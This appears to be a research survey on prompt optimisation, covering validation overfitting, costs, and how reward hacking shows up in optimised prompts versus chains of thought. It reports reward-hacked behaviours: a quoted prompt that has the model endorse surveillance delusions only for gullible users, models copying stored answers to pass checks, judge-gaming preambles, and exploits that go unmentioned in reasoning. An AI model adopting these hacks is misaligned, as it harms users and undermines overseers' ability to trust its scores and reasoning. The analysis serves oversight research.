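Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much luck inflates the winning prompt's validation score. Suppose that a search tries $k$ prompts on $n$ questions and that none is really better than the seed. If $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between a new prompt's score and the seed's, the best prompt will appear to gain about

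$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

The false gain therefore increases with the number of candidates, and using four times as many questions halves it. The researchers compared this estimate with the results of four searches in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote prompts for DeepSeek V4 Flash. All gains are in points.

| Search | Questions | Candidates | Gain expected from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
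|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 | **4.4** |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

Only one validation gain was larger than expected by chance, and it was also the only one that clearly carried over to the test set. The formula for the gain expected by chance is approximate because it treats the candidates as independent. Simulations by the same team gave somewhat smaller chance gains than the formula.

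Even a large validation gain may not carry over to the test set. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised the validation score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell from 0.822 to 0.789. The starting validation score was far below the starting test score, so SkillOpt may have fixed a problem that the test questions didn't have.

The formula also shows a weakness in the headroom test. Suppose a developer tries 15 prompts on 20 questions, and the differences in score vary by ten points from question to question. The best prompt would appear to gain four or five points even if none was better than the original. With a two-point threshold, the developer would often start a search when there was no real gain to find. Rescoring the best prompt on fresh questions would make the test more reliable.

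The choice of validation questions also matters. When Chen validated prompts for Qwen3-8B on the first 15 AIME problems in the list, the best prompt scored 73.3% on those problems but 46.0% on the test, slightly below the unoptimised prompt. The best prompt chosen using 15 random problems scored 66.7% on those problems and 55.3% on the test.

On IFBench, the control's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% in validation but 51.5% on the test. Luck explains only part of that gap, because the test uses new kinds of constraint. But Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between validation and test scores on IFBench across ten versions of GEPA, so choosing the prompt with the best validation score helped little there. On HotpotQA, the correlations were 0.89 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

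The usual measure of overfitting, the gap between final development and test scores, can exaggerate it. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports that a search raised accuracy on reasoning tasks from 0.40 to 0.80 on the development set, but from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test set. The final scores differ by 30 points, but the original prompt's scores already differed by 20, so only 10 points of the gap appeared during the search.

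### A fault the search never found

A search can also fail because its prompt writer misidentifies the problem. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a seriously flawed seed prompt, which they describe as GEPA's official seed. It told the target model, Qwen3-4B, to write its final answer before its working, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. This seed scored 23.81% on GSM8K, compared with about 85% for a well-formed one. GEPA's search lowered accuracy further, to 13.50%.

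When the model gave wrong answers, the prompt writer produced advice on arithmetic, such as breaking the problem into parts and verifying each calculation. The advice was sensible, but the model could follow it only after giving its answer. Liu and colleagues classified the prompt writer's explanations in several searches, and none mentioned the order of the two fields. This was also true when GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen3-8B as the prompt writer.

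The drop in accuracy is harder to explain than the failure to improve because, as with Merge on IFBench, the final prompt must have matched or beaten the seed in validation before doing much worse on the test.

The researchers' method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same seed. It gives the prompt writer a list of common faults and sometimes starts again from a blank prompt. Its designers knew about this fault, so the result doesn't show how well VISTA would find an unfamiliar one. A simpler precaution is to start the search from two or three differently structured seeds.

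Weak starting prompts can also make an optimiser look good. Singhal and colleagues had models revise their own prompts. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B gained nine points on PlanBench, where its first prompts had been poor, but no other gain exceeded three points.

### What changed in the answers

A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning. In October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues reported that GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500. The average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final answer, in a box, and to keep exact values such as 12π.

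The researchers then inspected every problem whose result had changed. GEPA's prompt corrected 18 answers and spoiled four:

- In 12 of the 18 corrected cases, the model had originally used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving an answer.
- In the other six, the original answer was mathematically right but in a form that the scorer rejected, such as "106" where the answer key had "106°".

They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a visible error in reasoning. An answer within the token limit is more useful than none, so the gain is real for anyone working under that limit. But it is weak evidence of better mathematics, because a higher limit and more lenient scoring might have produced much of the same gain with the original prompt.

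Qwen3.8-27B improved too, from 82.8% to 90.4%. GEPA helped neither model on HotpotQA, and for Qwen it returned the seed prompt unchanged. Prompts the researchers wrote by hand lowered both models' scores by more than two points. GEPA's earlier success on HotpotQA was on a different task. The system in the GEPA paper had to search for its documents, and much of GEPA's prompt explained how to search, whereas here the model received ten paragraphs that included the two it needed.

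An optimised prompt can also raise a score while worsening something the score doesn't measure. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to optimise a prompt for Qwen3-8B's rating at a game. The rating rose, but the number of distinct games in 200 against the same opponent fell from 96 to 6.

### What a fair comparison needs

These results can be used to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. If a method's score has a standard deviation of four points between searches, and each of two methods runs $r$ times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $4\sqrt{2/r}$. With three runs each, that is 3.3 points, so only a difference of about 6.5 points, or two standard errors, would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 14 runs of each method. Testing both methods on the same questions removes the large effect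 of question difficulty, but not the variation between searches.

The comparison should include the original prompt, a competent hand-written one, and a generate-and-select search like Chen's. All the searches need the same budget, preferably tested at several sizes. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which tests a modified version of GEPA, reports two studies of dialogue tasks in which the modified version's early lead over GEPA narrowed as the budget grew. A comparison at one small budget would have favoured the method that improved first. Measuring the budget only in rollouts can also be unfair if one method uses a more expensive model to write prompts.

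Developers should keep the test questions out of the search and include new kinds of input if they expect them in use. In one of the *AdaGEPA* experiments, the modified version led by 7.7 points on new dialogues about services used in the search and by 5.2 points on dialogues about other services.

Total cost includes the search and every later use of the prompt. In Chen's experiments, GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA came to 2,105 tokens, while the control's came to 591. A longer prompt can still save money if it shortens the answers enough. For Qwen3.8-27B on MATH-500, GEPA's prompt increased the input from 163 tokens to 1,414 and cut the output from about 1,220 to 840, so the total per answer rose 63%, from 1,382 to 2,253. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the ratio Chen uses for GPT-4.1 Mini, each answer with the longer prompt would cost about 5% less.

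## Reward hacking written into the prompt

Prompt optimisation has to put any reward hack it finds into the prompt, whereas reinforcement learning stores it in the weights, which nobody can read directly. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether a reader can find the instructions for the hack in the prompt, and whether deleting them stops the hacking.

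Developers often look for reward hacking in a model's chain of thought, but Biddulph and Carroll give several reasons why this can fail. The model may run with its reasoning turned off, or its reasoning may become nonsensical. It also doesn't need to write out a decision it can make in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the network. Monitoring covers only the tasks that have come up so far, and finding a bad strategy gives the developer no direct way to remove it. By contrast, a developer can read a system prompt before anyone uses the model, and can edit it to remove a bad strategy.

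### Three rewards with a deliberate flaw

Studying reward hacking takes two scores. The proxy reward is the one that the search tries to raise, and the true reward measures what the developer wants. Wahi writes their averages for a model's behaviour $\pi$ as $\hat{J}(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$, and defines the gap as

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

A step that raises $\hat{J}$ while $J$ falls is a sign that the search has begun to exploit the scoring.

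Biddulph and Carroll built three settings in which the two rewards come apart, and optimised for the proxy with both GEPA and reinforcement learning:

- **Hinted MMLU.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The proxy rewards following the hint when there is one, and answering correctly otherwise.
- **Targeted Sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about mistaken or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically and others check it. The proxy rewards agreeing with the trusting users only, so the model gains by working out who is gullible.
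- **Word Chain.** The model builds chains in which neighbouring words form phrases, such as "rock", "roll", "dice", and then criticises its own work. The judge reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can cost reward. The model gains by insisting that every link is sound.

All three resemble faults that could occur by accident. Training data can contain leaked answers, users' approval can reward flattery, and claims in the work about its own quality can sway a judge.

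One of GEPA's prompts for Targeted Sycophancy instructs the target model to check the notes on the user first. If the user consults doctors or lawyers, or cross-checks facts, the model should treat the user's suspicion as a delusion or a stress reaction. If the user acts on advice "without review", the model should treat the suspicion as true and support it with talk of hidden surveillance and advanced technology. A sample reply for the trusting user includes the line "You are not paranoid; your awareness is your defense."

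The optimised prompts also reflected less harmful parts of the reward. They often included an instruction to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matches a scoring criterion for suggesting that the user talk to a human. A developer who inherited the reward without documentation could have learned about that criterion from the prompt.

### The prompt compared with the chain of thought

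There is little hacking to describe when a model rarely hacks, so Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the prompts optimised by GEPA described the exploit and whether the chains of thought of models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it. In all three settings, a large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought.

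In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models only sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that the user's idea was false. They very rarely mentioned that they were treating users differently depending on how trusting each user was, and when they did, they described it much less clearly than GEPA's prompts did. With a GEPA prompt, the target model also explained the strategy clearly in its chain of thought, presumably because it was working from written instructions.

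This comparison is between one prompt that governs every answer and many chains of thought that each cover one answer. Occasional mentions of an exploit can be enough to reveal that a trained model is hacking. If 10% of its hacked answers mention the exploit, and the mentions are independent, a reader of 30 hacked answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one mention. But that reader would miss most individual hacks, and would probably miss a rule that the model almost never writes down.

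The choice of tasks also favoured the prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. In *Where Does Hint Following and Concealment Arise?*, Dhoot describes a test of eleven models that readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required calculation, the models had to write it out in their chains of thought. Hacks that require planning should therefore be easier to see, as Biddulph and Carroll expect for coding tasks.

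### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll call their remedy prompt sanitisation. A language model reads the optimised prompt and deletes the instructions that describe reward hacking. This generally lowered the hacking rate and the proxy reward, and raised the true reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, it stopped the hacking.

The true reward can rise because the search finds useful instructions along with the exploit. In a shortened version of the Targeted Sycophancy prompt, sanitisation removed the step that sorts users into sceptics and believers. It kept the advice once meant for sceptics, which now applies to everyone: to point out the lack of scientific evidence, cite psychology, stress and fatigue, and make practical recommendations.

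That example combines sanitisation with a separate method for shortening prompts, though the experiments did not run the two together. Shortening removes the parts of a prompt that add nothing to the reward, which in the original prompt included many lines about bold text and paragraph order. Without those lines, a reader could find the exploit much more easily.

Because sanitising the prompt lowers its proxy reward, a search resumed from the sanitised prompt would be rewarded for putting the exploit back. Developers therefore need to sanitise the prompt after the search has finished, or repair the reward before running another. Biddulph and Carroll suggest using optimised prompts to find such repairs. Advice in a prompt to follow hints shows that the training data needs cleaning, and advice to give a confident self-assessment shows that the judge should see the word chain without the commentary.

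### What a reader can miss

Sometimes the sanitising model removed the main description of an exploit but left text that still caused some hacking. In Hinted MMLU, some hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer. A prompt that described the target model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often, even though the prompt didn't tell it to. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers can have the same effect. The sanitised prompts still caused less hacking than the originals, and Biddulph and Carroll think a person could spot most of these remnants by looking for lines that seem out of place.

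An optimised prompt may not reveal an exploit that the target model already used before the search, because the search had no need to write it down. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked the target model to explain "with a ruthlessly critical eye" how strong each phrase was. The model often wrote no criticism at all, so it was already avoiding the penalty before the search began. Biddulph and Carroll solved the problem by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. For a real task, a developer might have to start with a model that doesn't already hack.

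A readable prompt can also have an effect that is hard to guess from reading it. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by running GEPA with a reward for lowering GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths. The prompt writer could add distracting material such as trivia, but could not contradict the task or remove any information needed to solve it. The search used AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers tested the resulting prompt on the 30 problems of AIME-2025, with five attempts at each. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

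Most of the model's responses ended with the literal placeholder for a final answer, copied from the formatting instruction, instead of an answer, so the model had not necessarily become worse at maths. The same instruction had worked in the clean prompt. A reviewer of the adversarial prompt would have seen a valid task description surrounded by harmless facts, and only a test run would have exposed the fault. Agrawal and colleagues were searching for such a prompt, so the result doesn't show how often one arises by accident.

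Readers can also struggle to identify which line of a prompt caused an effect. Giummarra and colleagues examined a prompt that had lowered performance and included a rule about giving complete answers. Because GEPA's prompt contained similar rules, they attributed the decline to the prompt as a whole rather than to that rule. Removing a suspicious line and retesting is more informative than reading alone, but lines can also interact.

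How readable a prompt is also depends on the optimiser. Gradient-based methods can find random-looking strings of tokens that control a model, and the trained prompt writer in *RLPrompt* produced gibberish. Biddulph and Carroll saw no uninterpretable prompts from GEPA, and don't expect any unless someone trains the prompt writer to produce them. But they also suggest using reinforcement learning to improve the prompt writer. RLPE shows that this can work without making prompts unreadable, although its reward measures only the target model's accuracy, so it doesn't encourage readable prompts.

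### Learning from a trained teacher

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much proxy reward as reinforcement learning. This may be because some strategies are hard to put into words. GEPA may also have missed strategies that a prompt could have described, because it makes a few large revisions while reinforcement learning makes many small updates.

To help the search, Biddulph and Carroll trained a teacher model on the same task with reinforcement learning, then showed GEPA examples of the teacher's behaviour. This closed part of the gap, and it helped even when the examples left out the teacher's chain of thought. Prompting could therefore recover some of the missing reward, but GEPA had not found the prompts to do so on its own.

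The method could also help a developer find out what an already trained model has learned. The prompt writer studies the model's answers and turns its strategies into instructions. The resulting prompt can explain only the behaviour it reproduces. If a prompted model recovers four-fifths of the trained model's gain, the remaining fifth could come partly from a strategy that isn't in the prompt, and that could be the strategy the developer most needs to know about.

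The lower proxy reward suggests that a prompt search may miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find. A developer who used prompt optimisation to check a training environment could therefore conclude too soon that it has no exploits. The lower reward is not a problem in itself when the reward encourages hacking.

### Which method finds more loopholes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with methods that leave the weights fixed, giving each the same number of rollouts. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before a known loophole was closed, 20 are synthetic with planted loopholes, and 20 retell the synthetic cases in fictional worlds.

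The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring rubric and proposes a strategy. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the strategy into actions from a hidden list, simulates the consequences and returns a score. The prompt includes an instruction to get a high score but doesn't mention loopholes. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the software writes a patch that forbids it and adds the patch to the next prompt, so the model has to try a different strategy.

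In one case, an airline's rules reward a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The trained model combined several tricks in one plan, including "hidden city" tickets, in which the passenger leaves at a stopover and skips the last flight. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments on the benchmark's list.

Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three alternatives. Best-of-n uses all its rollouts in one round, with no patches. IterPrompt uses the same model and the same growing list of patches as reinforcement learning, but doesn't update the weights. EvoPrompt has a language model combine and mutate earlier candidates. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

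| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | **60.60** |
| IterPrompt | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | **52.39** | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | **61.25** | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that updating the weights finds better loopholes than search with fixed weights can. The historical results support this, but EvoPrompt narrowly beat reinforcement learning on the synthetic cases, and two methods clearly beat reinforcement learning on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented case centres on a planted loophole, which leaves little else to find, whereas real regulations have several interacting weaknesses.

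Comparing IterPrompt with reinforcement learning best isolates the effect of the weight updates, because the two methods differ in little else. Reinforcement learning outperformed IterPrompt by 18 points on the historical cases, five on the synthetic ones and one on the fictional ones. The updates therefore seem to help most where there are many loopholes to find.

Some of the difference comes from the quality of the strategies. A judge rated EvoPrompt's historical strategies at 1.9 out of 4 for feasibility, compared with 2.8 for both IterPrompt and reinforcement learning. The software that matched strategies to known loopholes agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. Training on the historical cases also transferred to the invented ones. The best checkpoint beat direct training on the invented cases by more than 15 points, which would put it ahead of every method in the table, although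 choosing the checkpoint by its results inflates its score.

The experiment supports the worry that searches with fixed weights can miss exploits. However, none of the fixed-weight methods tested was similar to GEPA, which uses written feedback and produces a reusable prompt, so the experiment does not show how many exploits GEPA would miss.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that removing exploits one at a time has limits. They continued training for 100 rounds in five historical cases. Scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many later strategies kept the original mechanism but were worded more like the patches. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average, and it tended to miss those that relied on procedural ambiguity. A language model that sanitises a prompt could miss similar loopholes.

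### Small edits and large effects

Weight training can reach more behaviours than a prompt can, which might suggest that it is always more exposed to reward hacking. Wahi examines this idea mathematically. If every behaviour that a set of prompts can produce, $\Pi_P$, is also available by changing the weights, $\Pi_W$, then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_P} g(\pi) \le \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_W} g(\pi).$$

The worst exploit that fine-tuning could find by changing a model's weights is at least as bad as the worst that could be found by changing its prompt. But this doesn't determine which exploit a particular search will find, and a prompt search may find a serious one sooner.

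Wahi illustrates the point with an invented system that has only five possible outputs. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at the start. The other overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. Three simple mathematical procedures stand in for weight training, prompting and best-of-n selection. These are the true rewards, on a scale from zero to one, at the strongest optimisation that Wahi considers:

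| Procedure | Flaw in rare outputs | Flaw in a common output |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Flexible change (weight training) | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Restricted change (prompting) | **0.60** | 0.04 |
| Best of 4,096 outputs | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the first flaw, weight training and selection raised the true reward to about 0.67 and 0.68, then began to exploit the proxy. The prompting procedure couldn't change the model's behaviour enough to do the same. The second flaw required only a small change, and prompting ended with a lower true reward than weight training. The exact ranking depends on where each procedure stops, and real prompts don't follow Wahi's formula. Still, the example shows why limiting how far a procedure can move the model gives little protection when the flaw lies close to what the model already does. Wahi cites a similar production case, in which a prompt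 raised a judge's score by using the judge's favoured vocabulary.

Limiting how much the behaviour changes gives a firmer guarantee. If the proxy's error varies within a range of width $M$, and $d$ is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old, the gap can change by at most

$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

With $M = 1$ and $d = 0.02$, that is 0.1. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is meant to keep $d$ small. A cap on prompt edits, like the one in SkillOpt, limits the amount of new text but not $d$, because one short line can change nearly every answer. Wahi therefore recommends measuring changes in behaviour on a separate set of inputs as well as counting edits.

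### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Prompt optimisation often changes the chain of thought, for example by adding instructions to use more steps or check the answer. This can improve the computation behind the answer, or only the written reasoning that accompanies it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if an outside reader can use it to detect the behaviour of interest. A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor without being a full record of the computation.

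On tasks that take several steps, the text a model writes can be part of the computation, so a prompt that changes the written steps can change the result. The flawed GEPA seed did so badly because it had the model answer before showing its working.

The link between the written reasoning and the answer is weaker when the model can choose the answer in a single forward pass, for example by following a simple hint. It can then write a plausible argument for that answer, so a prompt that asks for more careful reasoning may produce only a more careful justification. Scoring the reasoning with a rubric could make this worse. If the answer earns its reward through an exploit and the rubric penalises any mention of that exploit, the easiest way to score well on both is to keep using the exploit and stop mentioning it.

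OpenAI tested how well frontier models could control what appeared in their chains of thought, and the models did surprisingly badly. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, while further training and longer reasoning reduced it. OpenAI considers the poor control good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. But it is a drawback for prompt optimisation, because it suggests that instructions about how to reason may only weakly affect models trained to reason. If later models gain more control, prompts will shape their written reasoning more easily, and that reasoning will be weaker evidence of what the models are doing.

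Optimised prompts can also give a monitor less text to check. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that watching a model's reasoning catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. But GEPA's prompt for MATH-500 cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's output by about a third, and CASD's prompts let GPT-5.4-mini do well on household tasks with its reasoning turned off.

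In such cases, some of the strategy has moved from the chain of thought into the prompt. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A readable prompt makes the general policy easier to audit and gives investigators an exact record of the instructions the model was given. It doesn't show how the model applied them to a particular user, so monitoring individual decisions still requires examining the model's reasoning and actions.

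## An optimised prompt that learned to please its judge

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately built flaws into their rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes unintended reward flaws in prompt searches that ran for months in production. Most of the searches improved prompts for reviewing contracts and other legal documents.

In the compliance tasks, the target model read a contract clause, decided whether it broke a policy, quoted the offending text and explained the problem. Software compared the decision and quotation with a human reviewer's, and a judge decided whether the explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

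The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. One revision of the prompt made the target model begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, a gain Wahi calls "lexical camouflage", while the target model's precision in finding defects did not change.

In the previous section's terms, the proxy reward (the pass rate) rose while the true reward (the quality of the review) apparently stayed the same. A developer watching only for a fall in quality would have missed the widening gap.

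Some of the explanations may have deserved to pass all along. In another case, the target model and the reviewer gave different but valid reasons why a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The judge failed the target model's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The jump to 80.0% therefore shows that the pass rate was a poor measure of quality, not that the explanations got worse.

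The samples were also small, with at most 19 cases in each compliance suite. At that size, a rate of 23.1% must be 3 out of 13. No count out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates seem to come from different numbers of explanations.

Two other incidents did more damage. In one, faulty software labelled some clauses as compliant when reviewers had judged them non-compliant, and the search deleted correct tax rules from the prompt to match the labels. In another suite, target models with access to files found stored results and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% (47 out of 47), compared with 68.1% without file access.

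### Trying to fix the judge

Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its prompt. The judge rated 54 directories of code on a scale of one to five and was too lenient. One library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it a four and described the error handling as defensive.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
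|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a related fault in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | **28** | **0.57** |

Only the last change helped. Until then, the judge gave its score first and then wrote reasons to fit, much as GEPA's flawed seed prompt made Qwen3-4B answer before working through the problem. Wahi concludes that a fixed output order works better than advice because the judge has to follow it. The evidence comes from single runs, with five more matches than in round five and three more than at the start.

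The final prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the subset used for tuning but only 51.9% on the full suite. The paper gives the subset's size as 15 directories in one passage and 10 in another. If it was 15, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi treats the drop as overfitting, but the source of the ratings may also have changed. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A language model, tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average, rated the rest. The 51.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, and part of the drop could come from differences between that model and the engineers.

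### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Wahi's response was a system called PROCTOR, which takes the final decision away from language models. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a revision and a third reviews it, but none of them can run tests or change the prompt. A separate coordinating agent does both, under fixed rules:

- Software rejects any revision that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five for an approved restructuring), tells the target model to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The reviewing model cannot reverse a rejection.
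- After each accepted revision, the system reruns the training cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.
- Suites with at least 20 cases have a fixed held-out set, which the prompt writer never sees.
- Some suites include a "canary", a case whose expected answer no honest analysis would produce. A pass triggers an investigation.

The canary began by accident. One answer key listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and the target models that copied stored answers "passed" that case.

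Over about 50 rounds of search, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. Six involved revisions that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another involved a revision that replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the judge's replies after that and silently recorded a three for everything. Because three was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Wahi counts this among the checks' successes, but says elsewhere that the search had promoted the prompt and only a human audit caught it.

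These checks might not have stopped the preamble, which could fit within the edit limit, kept the output format and raised the pass rate. Scores on held-out cases would probably have improved too if the same judge had graded them. In the companion framework paper, Wahi notes that new inputs can generally expose memorised cases, but exposing a shortcut that works on the judge for any input requires a different evaluator. DRPO had the same weakness, since versions of GPT-4 Turbo both guided its search and scored its final test. In the contract case, the separate measure of precision revealed the problem.

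The reviewer might have flagged the preamble, but it is also a language model. When it rejects a draft, the prompt writer gets up to three attempts and keeps the earlier objections, so it can learn what this reviewer accepts.

Wahi's best evidence of real improvement has a similar weakness. On 100 contract-editing cases, a search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, and a language model judged both sets.

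The feedback needs protection as well, because tampering with it can make optimised prompts less safe, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi's framework paper compares three ways of exploiting a flawed score: updating weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts.

Weight updates can make a rare exploit common, but the model must first produce it by chance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model with GRPO against several judges. They could predict which flaw the model would exploit first by multiplying how often it already produced the faulty output by how often the judge accepted it. Neither rate alone predicted this as well. A prompt writer may rely less on chance if it can read the judge's verdicts and work out what the judge favours.

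Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The more outputs there are to choose from, the more likely the winner's score is too high. As $n$ grows, true quality can therefore rise at first and then fall. Under the assumptions in their proof, it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had earlier found that both best-of-n and reinforcement learning eventually harmed true quality. Reinforcement learning needed a larger change in behaviour than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to harm them.

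Selection can move a model's behaviour only so far. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence of the selected outputs $\pi^{(n)}$ from the original model $\pi_0$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_0\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Earlier papers had treated the right-hand side as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues show that it can be far too high. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With four samples, the true divergence is 0.46 and the bound is 0.64. The bound keeps rising as $n$ grows, although the true value never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

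Putting this into the previous section's formula, $M\sqrt{d/2}$, gives a limit on how much the gap can change. With $M = 1$, best-of-4 can change the gap by at most 0.56. From 20 samples upwards, the limit is above 1, but the gap can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the formula gives no protection.

A limit on prompt length provides no such bound. It makes the number of possible prompts finite but doesn't restrict what any of them does. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 1% of questions, and adding "Always answer yes" raises this to 99%. Best-of-n with a scorer that rates "yes" higher would need 459 samples per question to have the same effect. A 500-word addition about tone, by contrast, might change almost nothing. A limit on edits per round is weaker still, because small edits accumulate over rounds.

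Even a limit on behavioural change can mislead, as Wahi shows with three possible outputs. In the contract case, suppose a model writes three kinds of explanation equally often: vague ones, ones full of the judge's favourite terms, and irrelevant ones. All are worthless, so the true reward is always 0. The judge gives 1 to the second kind and 0 to the others, so the average gap between the judge's score and the true reward equals the second kind's share of the explanations. The first three rows use Wahi's numbers, and the last applies best-of-2 to the same model.

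| Behaviour | Vague | Judge's terms | Irrelevant | KL from the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Small change | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-2 | 22% | 56% | 22% | 0.10 | **0.56** |

The size of the gap depends on which outputs become more common. The large change moves about 20 times as far as the small one but makes the exploit rarer. Best-of-2 produces the widest gap with only a moderate change because it selects outputs directly by the judge's score.

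Experiments also suggest that penalising distance is not enough. When Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning in three of their simulated regulations, the model found nearly as many loopholes as before.

The three methods can also reinforce one another. A prompt can make an exploit common, selection can make it more common still, and training on the selected outputs can store it in the weights. The best-of-n bound then applies only to the distance from the prompted model, not from the original one.

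### Prompt hygiene and prompt hacking

A prompt is easier to read if the search keeps it short and clear. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), who also developed RLPE, measured this quality, which they called "prompt hygiene". Their method uses comparisons instead of scores. A judge sees the outputs of two prompts, but not the prompts themselves, then picks the better set and explains why. A prompt writer then revises the losing prompt. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, adds an instruction to change as little as possible.

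The methods were tested on 148 requests with exact constraints, such as a word limit, chosen because GPT-4o had failed each one at least once in 20 attempts. Each search improved the prompt for a single request. A language model graded the prompts from zero to six for readability, appropriate detail and ease of maintenance.

| Prompts | Requests passed in all 20 runs | Length compared with original | Hygiene grade | Flagged for prompt hacking |
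|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none, by selection | 1 | 5.50 | 12.8% |
| TextGrad | **84.5%** | 14.7 times | 2.76 | 85.8% |
| PrefPO | 82.4% | 4.7 times | 5.16 | 37.2% |
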